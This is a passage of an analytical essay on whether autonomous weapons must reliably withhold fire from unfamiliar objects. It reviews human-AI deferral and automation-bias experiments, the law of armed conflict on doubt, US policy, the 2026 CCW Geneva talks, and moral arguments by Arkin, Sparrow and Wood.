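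## Experiments on people who are told the machine is unsure

A weapon that abstains may refer the object to an operator. Engineers often estimate the benefit of such referrals by simulation, using decisions that people made without AI. This assumes that people decide the same way after a machine abstains. Two experiments tested this assumption, and it did not fully hold in either.

### Cases the machine hands over

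In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to decide whether a picture contained an animal. The AI answered when its score was clearly high or low, and deferred to a person otherwise. The researchers showed 198 volunteers, recruited online, 80 deferred pictures each, 20 with each of four messages. They chose the pictures so that the AI's guess was right for half of them.

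| Message with the picture | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's guess | about 56% |
| The AI deferred, and its guess | about 59% |

People did best when they learned only that the AI had deferred, perhaps because they expected a hard picture and concentrated more. Seeing the AI's guess hurt their performance. Compared with no message, a wrong guess lowered their accuracy by about 8.7 points, while a right one raised it by only about 5.1 (both figures are calculated from averages in the paper). People and the AI tended to fail on the same pictures, so a correct guess often matched what people already thought.

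This suggests hiding the classifier's label from a weapon's operator, but that may not be possible. If the weapon refers only objects that have passed its confidence threshold for "tank", the operator can infer the label from the referral.

Accuracy on the deferred pictures was also low. Individual volunteers in the original wildlife project were right about 96 percent of the time on a broader set of pictures, but here none of the messages raised average accuracy much above 60 percent, and guessing would give 50. An AI that defers when its confidence is middling refers ambiguous pictures, such as a distant animal on the horizon, which are hard for people too. An operator would probably do much better with a combine harvester in plain view, which is unfamiliar to the classifier but not to a person. Referral therefore seems more promising for objects unfamiliar to the classifier than for blurred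 ones.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 259 US clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician read nine cases and decided on treatments for three possible causes. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the second group, the researchers hid the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the decisions for which the researchers hid the prediction or, in the first group, would have hidden it.

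| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The remaining seven-point gap in accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. When the AI gave no prediction for a disease, clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it, although they had confirmed beforehand that a missing prediction didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, compared with 2 points among the others. The two groups also differed in age and training, so experience with such tools may not explain the difference.

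Operators who reacted like these clinicians would approve fewer attacks on referred objects, which would be safer for civilians. But the comparison may not hold, because a referral draws attention to something the software has found target-like. The experiment also idealised abstention, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and hid every wrong prediction. A real OOD check would miss some wrong predictions, and the operator would see those labels without a warning.

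### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert appeared. An OOD check could encourage omission, because an operator who sees no flag may take the label as verified. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they should follow. The paper's example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

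*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The description of the adviser also varied at random. In some rounds participants read that it had had "extensive testing and training", and in others that its testing was still under way.

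Among people who had made no mistakes in practice, about 20 percent of answers changed after advice from the well-tested AI and 16 percent after advice from the other. The description made little difference to people who had done badly in practice, who were the most likely to need advice. The estimated chance of switching also varied with familiarity with AI, rising from 19 percent for the least familiar to a peak of 29 percent, then falling to 22 percent for the most familiar. These results concern doubt about a whole system, and people may react differently to doubt about a single image.

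Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 percent of trials and the civilians in 18.2 percent. Cadets also switched answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The paper's tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact rates. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 percent, but they still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for this.

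The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and calls this algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading. The design would produce about 524 easy trials with AI advice for the cadets, and the paper counts 516, so the count seems to include nearly all of them. Cadets who had already given the right answer had no reason to switch, but the paper apparently counts keeping that answer as rejecting the advice.

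Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. The abstract of "Black Box Warfare", quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. Participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when many civilians might be harmed. Explanations of its recommendations reduced this aversion, which is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound.

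Accurate automation can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Teams are also susceptible. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* describes flight crews who received wrong automated cues. They followed wrong cues more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less with one another before deciding.

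### Soldiers who see a probability

A display can show how unsure the machine is instead of abstaining. Gardony, Whitig and Okano tested this on active-duty US soldiers in virtual reality and analysed the results of 29 (*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, 2024). A figure walked towards the soldier, who had to call it friend or enemy from its camouflage. A box always surrounded the figure, and in some blocks of trials a bar or a row of ten dots above it also showed the estimated probability that the figure was an enemy.

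The displays did not noticeably reduce errors overall, and they seem to have made soldiers less cautious about calling a figure an enemy. When soldiers called a distant figure in an unmixed uniform an enemy, they were wrong about 18 percent of the time with only the box and about 33 percent of the time with the dots. In combat, each of those mistakes could mean shooting at a friend. The sample was small and the ranges of uncertainty overlap (6 to 34 percent and 20 to 47 percent), so the size of the effect is doubtful. Soldiers also took only 3.3 seconds on average to respond, which leaves little time to think about a probability.

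Other military studies found small or different effects. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran shoot-or-don't-shoot experiments for the Australian Army in 2024, described in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. AI labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where people relied on what they could see for themselves. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) compared ways to show uncertainty about targets on a military map. Users understood the situation better with permanent labels than when they had to hover to see details, but the study had few users and measured awareness rather than wrongful attacks.

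### From volunteers to soldiers

The size of these effects doesn't generalize reliably to other people or tasks. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, and cadets are only a proxy for officers with years of service. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other tasks or levels of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but the other messages affected them somewhat differently.

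The direction of one effect seems more dependable, since wrong advice misled online volunteers, cadets and clinicians. It would probably mislead soldiers under fire too. It is harder to predict whether they would accept too much advice or too little, because no participant risked killing anyone, and the Israeli results suggest that high stakes increase distrust.

An experiment on individuals also leaves out the organisation around them. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed such a procedure would make the same mistakes as one with automation bias, and training the operator would not prevent them.

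### Fifty referrals an hour

If a weapon screens 1,000 objects an hour and refers 5 percent of them to a single operator, the operator has an average of 72 seconds for each of the 50 referrals. Bondi and colleagues allow only 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult wildlife picture, but those pictures, unlike targets, can wait until the next day.

Referrals also come in bunches. If 50 an hour arrive at random and each takes a minute to judge, the operator is busy five sixths of the time, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of two and a half minutes before the operator looks at a referral. A weapon moving at 50 metres per second flies 7.5 kilometres in that time. If each judgement takes 30 seconds, the average wait falls to about 11 seconds.

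The figure of 72 seconds also holds only for one weapon in familiar conditions. An operator who oversees ten such weapons has 7.2 seconds per referral, close to the shorter limit in the aircraft experiments. If snow raises the share of referrals from 5 to 20 percent, an operator with one weapon has only 18 seconds for each. In the radar experiments by Rainey and colleagues, changing from simulated to real images increased the share of flags far more than that.

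Most referrals may be needless. Suppose two of the 1,000 objects are truly unfamiliar, and the check flags 80 percent of unfamiliar objects and 5 percent of familiar ones. It would produce about 50 false alarms an hour and 1.6 correct ones, so only one referral in 32 would concern an unfamiliar object. If the classifier is usually right about familiar objects, an operator who approves its label every time will seldom be wrong. This can lead to alert fatigue, where people get so many needless alerts that they learn to ignore them all.

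The experiments were too short to measure how operators behave after several hours on shift. The aircraft task had ten rounds, the clinicians judged nine cases, and the virtual-reality session lasted about an hour and a half. A force could check its own operators by occasionally inserting a test image of a known civilian object and recording whether they still reject it as a target after several hours.

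### When nobody can be asked

An operator can't help if an enemy jams the radio link, or if the engagement ends before an answer arrives. The drone in the earlier example recognises an object 1 kilometre away, 20 seconds before impact. If the image and the reply take 4 seconds to transmit, and the drone must break off at least 5 seconds before impact, the operator has 11 seconds to decide. If the object only becomes recognisable at 400 metres, 8 seconds before impact, the operator has no time to decide.

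The designers therefore need a rule for when no reply comes. If the system attacks by default, jamming disables the safeguard. If it holds fire instead, the check still works as a filter, and the force loses only the chance to reverse a refusal.

In the earlier school-bus example, the weapon with the check made 15.8 right engagements and 4 wrongful ones. Suppose an operator then reviews the 16 buses and roughly 4 armoured vehicles that the check refused, and judges 90 percent of each kind correctly. The operator would approve about 3.6 of the armoured vehicles but also 1.6 of the buses, bringing the totals to 19.4 right engagements and 5.6 wrongful ones.

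Asking a person instead of holding fire can only add attacks, some of which may be wrongful. If a wrongful engagement is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, referral is worthwhile only if the operator judges 99.75 percent of the refused objects correctly. A person with time and a clear daylight view of a bus might manage that, but the accuracy that Bondi and colleagues measured on ambiguous pictures was far lower.

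A lost link therefore makes the force miss lawful targets but causes no extra wrongful engagements, provided the weapon holds fire. Missing those targets gives commanders a reason to loosen the threshold or treat an operator's silence as permission to attack, and the pressure to do so will be greatest where jamming is heaviest. An enemy could add to that pressure by disguising vehicles to look unfamiliar. The four buses that the check accepted are never referred to an operator, even when the link works.

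## What law and policy require when there is doubt

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to hold back when they are unsure what or whom they are about to hit, so a commander who treats an operator's silence as permission to attack may be breaking the law. The most detailed rules on such doubt are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

### Doubt, verification and cancellation

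Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether one of these is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

Article 57 adds duties before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide on the attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

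These rules resemble abstention, but an OOD check only partly matches them. Article 52(3) addresses doubt about how an object is being used, and assumes that the attacker already knows what the object is. A commander who sees a school and is unsure whether soldiers are firing from it must presume that they are not. A weapon that has mislabelled a combine harvester as a tank would not apply this presumption, because tanks don't normally serve civilian purposes. The duty to verify is the main rule for doubt about what an object is.

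The duty to cancel an attack doesn't fit OOD flags exactly either. It applies when an error becomes apparent. An OOD flag shows that the classifier's answer deserves less trust, but it rarely shows that the object is civilian. When a flag comes during the final dive, the attacker has lost the verification on which the attack depended, so the attack should stop unless something else confirms the target.

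### Who has to follow these rules

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not. Trumbull notes in a Lieber Institute article that distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality still bind the United States as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow and accept as binding.

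The presumption of civilian status has been more contentious. The 2015 edition of the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* said that customary law contains no such presumption, and argued that one might require more certainty than is possible in war. The department revised this passage in July 2023 to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

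The manual's rule is much closer to the Protocol's, but they still differ. Doubt is enough to protect a person under the Protocol, while the manual lets information that points to a military objective remove that protection. If a classifier gives someone a 0.91 probability of being an enemy soldier, that output could satisfy a literal reading of the manual, but a lawyer relying on the Protocol could still argue that the other 9 percent is doubt.

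### How much doubt is too much

Neither the Protocol nor the manual sets a numerical threshold for doubt. If the slightest doubt ruled out an attack, a weapon that relies on a softmax classifier could never attack, because softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly one.

States and courts have read the rule less strictly. When the United Kingdom joined the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only to substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether someone with the attacker's position and information could reasonably believe that the person was a combatant. Trumbull likewise writes that the law requires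 reasonable, good-faith assessments based on what combatants know or reasonably should know.

None of this wording sets a threshold, but the reject rule from the mathematics of withholding fire shows what a lenient reading would imply. If "substantial doubt" began at a one-in-three chance of error, a weapon could attack whenever its probability of being right was above 0.67. Under the reject rule, that threshold is right only if the harm of a wrongful attack is twice the benefit of a correct one, which is hard to defend when the mistake kills civilians.

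Lawyers have good reasons not to put a number on how much doubt is acceptable. Soldiers seldom know the probability that they are right, and what is reasonable depends on the time available, the alternatives and the danger of waiting. But the developer of an autonomous weapon has to choose a number. *Target Selection by Machines*, a Lieber Institute article on the duty to verify, points out that before the weapon is launched, people set the confidence a match must reach. The law leaves whoever sets that threshold to justify it.

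The same number can also mean very different amounts of doubt in different places, because the doubt depends on how many civilian objects are around, as in the school-bus example. A standard of reasonable belief can account for this, provided the commander knows roughly what is in the area.

### Whose doubt counts

The Protocol applies to people, and a classifier only produces scores. The commander is the one who holds beliefs, but may launch the weapon hours before it selects an object. One can therefore read the rules as requiring only that the commander have reasonable grounds at launch. On that reading, the OOD check is one feature of a weapon that the commander judges as a whole.

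*Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026), a legal working paper, reads the duty to verify more strictly, arguing that it applies to the actual person or object selected for attack. It divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character and singling out the individual target. An autonomous weapon selects its target after launch, often when no person is watching. An OOD check could do part of the reliability assessment at that moment, which is the only time there is an object to assess.

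The stricter reading seems better, because even if a commander verifies that the tanks in a valley belong to the enemy, the weapon may still mistake a harvester for a tank. However, if the duty to cancel an attack depends on what becomes apparent, this reading gives forces an incentive to choose weapons without an OOD check, so that less becomes apparent.

Shoker and Dorsey, writing about software that proposes targets to people, argue in *Testing the Limits* that an attacker's duty to do everything feasible can become more demanding when technology makes additional precautions feasible. By the same reasoning, a force that had a good OOD check and switched it off to hit more targets would struggle to claim that it had met this duty.

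It is harder to say whether the law requires a mediocre check. In the radar experiments by Rainey and colleagues, the check on the most accurate network rejected more than three correct answers for every mistake it caught. Feasibility depends on military circumstances as well as the danger to civilians, so a lawyer might reasonably require such a check on the edge of a town but not in an empty desert.

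### Limits on time and place

Trumbull argues that the uncertainty of autonomous weapons doesn't by itself make their use unlawful. He compares them with long-range conventional missiles, which the law doesn't forbid even though circumstances can change between launch and explosion. The law also doesn't hold combatants strictly liable for all the harm they do to civilians. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the weapon can do and on how and where the operator uses it.

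On this view, a commander can make up for not knowing which vehicle the weapon will hit by limiting when and where it operates, and by choosing a smaller warhead if civilians may be near. If hitting any vehicle the weapon is likely to select would be lawful, the commander does not need to know which one it will be. Trumbull warns that developers have to build in these controls at the design stage, because a commander can't set a limit that the weapon doesn't support.

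This argument shows convincingly that not all uncertainty is unlawful, but the comparison with missiles is imperfect. A missile crew usually chooses the target, and the doubt is about what has changed since launch. With an autonomous weapon, there is also doubt about which object it will select. Limiting when and where the weapon operates can address this added doubt if the commander knows which civilian objects it mistakes for targets and where they are, or if the area contains no civilian objects.

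Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the duties to verify targets and limit civilian harm assume that an attacker can foresee with sufficient confidence how a system will perform in the circumstances of its use. If nobody can anticipate a system's effects, nobody can limit them, so using it breaks the rules even when no civilian is harmed. The briefing covers software that supports human decisions, but its argument rests on rules that apply to every weapon.

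The two positions are closer than they look, because Human Rights Watch asks for sufficient confidence rather than certainty, and Trumbull holds commanders to what they should have known as well as what they knew. Human Rights Watch and Trumbull would probably disagree most about a weapon that tested well in one environment but is used in another where it hasn't been tested. If developers tested the weapon in a desert in summer and a commander launches it over snow, an OOD check that rejects most objects may prevent harm. But the commander still can't predict how the weapon will treat the objects it accepts, and a legal assessment requires that knowledge.

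### What US policy orders

The clearest instruction to abstain is in a policy document, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's constraints to terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. Under that wording, if the radio link is down and no input arrives, the weapon must break off.

*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the version that took effect on 25 January 2023 as the first major update since the 2012 original, whose drafting Scharre led. Even in this version, the clause does not list uncertainty about a target among its triggers. Suppose a weapon finds a harvester inside its permitted area, an hour before its time runs out, and labels it a tank with a confidence of 0.97. It can complete the engagement within its time and area limits, so those limits do not require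 it to stop.

A commander or developer could add familiarity to the constraints. If the mission orders set a maximum OOD score, exceeding it would have the same effect as leaving the permitted area. The directive's wording allows this but doesn't require it. The directive is an internal policy, so the United States can amend it without any other state's consent.

SEI helped the Pentagon's research and engineering office set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which has a guidebook for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons. SEI says the guidebook supports personnel working on weapons that use machine learning, with a focus on reliability and on how far operators trust the system. Such guidance can help testers measure how well a check works, but it does not require a weapon to hold fire.

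SEI's view of OOD detection also suggests limits to what a policy could achieve by requiring it. SEI treats it as a last line of defence because every method makes assumptions about what normal data look like, and developers can rarely verify those assumptions for all the ways conditions might change. SEI wants other safeguards to come first, including an analysis that separates the conditions a model was designed for from those in which its reliability is unknown.

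That analysis may be more useful to a commander than the OOD score. If it shows that nobody knows how the weapon performs in snow or below a certain altitude, the commander can exclude both conditions in the mission orders, and the directive's clause then applies to those limits. A thermometer and an altimeter, like a clock, can show that the weapon has left its limits. The OOD check would then only have to detect unfamiliar objects in approved conditions.

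### The elements agreed in Geneva

States have been trying to write international rules for these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a set of elements for a possible instrument, and it adopted them by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the convention's 128 member states accepted the text, which is not binding.

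Earlier drafts came closer to requiring a reliable capacity to abstain. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft from December, included limits on targets, duration and area, and provision for timely deactivation or self-destruction. The July 2026 draft, as described in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. It also called for tests in realistic and variable environments, and for adequate predictability and reliability in how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It set no numerical threshold for "adequate", but a developer would have had to show that the weapon recognises targets reliably when conditions change.

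Much of this met opposition in the final days. On 3 September the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that some delegations did not accept certain terms in the draft as agreed terms of humanitarian law, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Human Rights Watch reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted text no longer requires predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text.

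In a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair later summarised the elements that remained. They describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirm that humanitarian law applies, and require control and human judgment to ensure compliance. They also include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. These measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. In his summary, the chair mentioned no duty to withhold fire from unfamiliar objects.

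Requiring that a weapon's effects be understandable is weaker than requiring that the weapon be reliable. A commander can understand that a munition will dive on whatever it classifies as a tank without knowing how it classifies harvesters. If "anticipated effects" includes the mistakes the weapon makes in unfamiliar conditions, developers will have to produce evidence about those mistakes, which could include tests of an OOD check.

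The description of an autonomous weapon is broad. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 4 September that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of the main function its designers intended. It covers a weapon that is given only a category, such as tanks, and selects which tank to attack, but not a weapon sent against a particular formation that the attackers have identified. On that reading, it would include the drones that Ukrainian experts examined after the explosion in Zaporizhzhia, if their software selected its own target at a location the operators had programmed.

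In the same session, Türkiye put on record that "must" in the text reflects only obligations each state already has, and that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard. Other states may read the text differently, but on Türkiye's reading it would not change the law on doubt.

### What the Red Cross and the United States want

The Red Cross endorsed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. An OOD check is poorly suited to recognizing these soldiers, and the ban would spare developers that task. A surrendering soldier wears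 the same uniform as one who is fighting, and the difference may be a gesture that a small heat camera hardly shows.

The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout, so checking its image can't show when it stops being a lawful target. Excluding such objects avoids this problem without a detector. The restriction wouldn't protect a bus that the weapon mistakes for a troop carrier, because the weapon would still need to detect its error or hold fire.

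The United States opposes binding international rules and prefers national guidelines. Reuters adds that the US sought flexibility in the September text, including on the exercise of human judgment. Russia's delegate took a similar position at the United Nations session after the adoption, saying that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise control. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that another round of discussion without a clear aim would not settle the open questions.

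On 21 November 2026, at the end of a five-day review conference, the convention's members gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, the experts have until 2028 to advise whether the result should be a binding protocol or have some other legal status.

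Binding rules have wide support. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Campaigners have named the General Assembly as an alternative forum. It could adopt a treaty without the consent of the United States or Russia, though the treaty would not bind them unless they joined.

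After the conference, the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews reports that it again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. For weapons that use machine learning, the reach of a ban on unpredictable weapons would depend on how the treaty defined "unpredictable". Fang and colleagues proved that no detector can learn from familiar examples alone to recognise everything unfamiliar if there are no limits on what it may encounter. If a weapon counts as unpredictable whenever an unforeseen object could lead it to attack wrongly, the ban would cover almost any weapon that uses a learned classifier in open country. If a weapon counts as predictable once tests in the intended area show a tolerable rate of wrongful engagements, the ban would cover far fewer, and the negotiators would have to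 set that rate or leave it to each state.

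## Whether reliable abstention is a moral precondition

The law restrains people who attack in doubt, but it doesn't settle whether a weapon must be able to withhold fire from unfamiliar objects before anyone may let it choose targets. The moral argument for such a requirement has four steps:

1. People who use lethal force owe due care to those they may not attack.
2. In unfamiliar conditions, due care includes responding to signs of unfamiliarity.
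3. Once a weapon chooses its own targets, no person is there to respond.
4. The weapon must therefore respond, by reliably withholding fire.

If the argument is sound, a force that launches a weapon that cannot reliably abstain does wrong even if, by luck, the weapon hits only tanks.

### Testing the four steps

Few people would reject the first step, but due care doesn't require a guarantee that no civilian will be harmed. The military ethicist Nathan Wood (2026) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law lets attackers strike a military target knowing that civilians will die, provided they keep the harm as low as they can and it isn't excessive. The argument therefore can't require a weapon that never hits a harvester. "Reliably" has to mean reliably enough for the danger the weapon creates, and that danger differs from place to place.

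A gunner who has learned the enemy's vehicles from recognition cards sees a shape in his heat sight that fits none of them well. If he fires because "tank" is the nearest match, he is careless, even if the shape turns out to be a tank. But if a harvester looks exactly like a tank through the sight, firing at it may be a blameless mistake, because he had no sign that it was anything else. A force that uses an autonomous weapon has less of an excuse when it gets no such sign, since the weapon's developers chose the sensor and decided whether to add a check for unfamiliar objects.

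The third step is the weakest. In a book chapter on lethal robots, the roboticist Ronald Arkin writes that engineers use "autonomy" to mean delegating decisions to a machine that a human has programmed beforehand. So people have already chosen the region, the hour, the classes of target and the thresholds. They can prepare for any unfamiliar conditions they foresee, for instance by not launching over snow, but not for a particular harvester that nobody expected.

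Having a person present does not ensure a response either. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar (2026) warns against treating the presence of a human who authorises an attack as the central safeguard, and the experiments on deferral to operators support that warning. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on military uses of AI until, among other things, the speed and scale of these systems stay within what their users can mentally handle. If an operator approves fifty targets in a few minutes without examining them, nobody is responding to signs of unfamiliarity, and the argument then also applies to software that only recommends targets. Shoker and Dorsey complain that AI companies' public "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from such software.

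The fourth step moves too quickly from a duty that people have to something a machine must do, since a weapon has no duties. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a contribution to a Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) puts the burden on commanders, who must know enough about a weapon to vouch for its behaviour once they can no longer intervene. A commander could do this with good evidence either that the weapon will hold fire when it meets unfamiliar people or objects it is not permitted to attack, or that it won't meet any that it would wrongly attack. A commander who has neither kind of evidence can decide not to launch.

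The argument therefore supports making reliable abstention a precondition only where nobody can rule out the presence of protected people or objects that the weapon might mistake for targets. Several writers would reject even this limited requirement.

### Machines with nothing to protect

Arkin's case for autonomous weapons begins with their ability to hold fire. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010) argues that robots can act conservatively when they are unsure of a target because they don't need to protect themselves. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because he could die if he waits. A robot can wait, and if the car contains a bomb, the force loses a machine. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy, in which the robot takes on risk to protect the civilian.

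A weapon's lack of fear is a real advantage because it removes one cause of shooting in doubt, and it needs no breakthrough in engineering. But a conservative rule about when to fire helps only if the weapon registers low certainty. If a classifier gives a harvester a 97 percent probability of being a tank, the rule won't prevent the mistake.

Arkin was also cautious about the technology. He listed better target discrimination, especially between combatants and civilians, among the "daunting problems remaining". In the later essay, he expected success "not soon and not easily", and mainly in narrow situations in wars between states. He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, which is close to accepting a precondition, although his would cover much more than abstention.

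In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) responds to proposals that a weapon should contact a human whenever it encounters a situation its program can't resolve. He doubts that a machine could identify when to hold back, because recognising that an ethical question is difficult takes the same kind of deliberation as answering it. If people can't trust a machine's ethical judgements, he argues, they also can't trust it to identify the unreliable ones.

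Sparrow's inference seems right for moral judgement. A weapon would already have to understand what a clinic is for and what the attack would achieve to notice that the harm to a nearby clinic might be excessive. The inference is too strong for perception. A program that confuses two breeds of dog may still detect that a handwritten digit is not a dog, and a thermometer can show that a weapon has left its tested conditions without identifying anything. In experiments, detectors often flagged noise and unrelated photographs almost perfectly, but did much worse on objects that resembled the known classes. The inference therefore fails when the whole scene is unfamiliar, but is close to the truth when an unfamiliar object resembles the known targets, such as a harvester among tanks.

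### Making fewer mistakes than soldiers

Some people think only the total number of wrongful deaths matters. On this view, a force should use a weapon that kills fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same task, however badly the weapon abstains. If the weapon would kill two civilians and soldiers would kill three, a commander who sends the soldiers because the weapon abstains poorly causes one more civilian death.

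Arkin supports this view with a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and Marines in Iraq, in which about 10 percent reported mistreating non-combatants and 17 percent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. He writes that if robots can do better, there may even be a moral imperative to use them. But the survey answers mostly concern anger and contempt. They don't measure how often a calm soldier mistakes a harvester for a tank, which is the relevant comparison for an OOD check.

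Sparrow rejects the human record as a standard. A soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't justify it by pointing out that others kill three. Soldiers could always refrain from deliberate or negligent killing, so Sparrow suggests that the right standard is perfection. But a mistake made despite due care is neither deliberate nor negligent, so the standard he describes requires never being careless rather than never being wrong. A force could still fail that standard with a weapon that outperforms soldiers. If the weapon kills two civilians for every ten combatants where soldiers kill three, and an easily added check would have reduced the two to one, leaving out the check was negligent.

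People who care only about the total number of wrongful engagements should also favor the cheap check, because the weapon makes fewer of them with it. They have a further reason to want abstention, which is that nobody knows before the fighting starts how often a weapon will engage in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose soldiers make 3 wrongful engagements in every 100, whatever the conditions, while a weapon makes 2 in conditions like its tests and 20 in unfamiliar ones. If 5 percent of its engagements happen in unfamiliar conditions, the weapon averages 2.9, slightly better than the soldiers. At 10 percent it averages 3.8, which is worse. A check that stopped the weapon in unfamiliar conditions would keep it near its tested rate, whatever the share turned out to be.

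One version of the comparison is based on what civilians prefer. Sparrow discusses a claim by Brian Williams that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, because the army did far more damage. Sparrow replies that a choice between two threats to one's life is coerced and so can't count as meaningful consent. That seems correct, though the preference may still be good evidence about which threat is worse.

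### Bombs, shells and mines

Wood argues that critics of autonomous weapons misread the principle of distinction, which requires people to direct their attacks at military targets but doesn't require the weapon to tell targets from civilians. Rifles, hand grenades and artillery shells can't make that distinction.

Wood gives an example called Urban HQ. An enemy command centre in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries, and the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision bomb, which would kill everyone in the building and slightly endanger an office block next door, or send a small armed drone that recognises combat dress and weapons. The attacker expects the drone to kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver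 for a pistol. Wood concludes that the law would forbid the bomb and require the drone. A rule that barred the drone because it abstains poorly, and left the attacker with the bomb, would lead to more civilian deaths.

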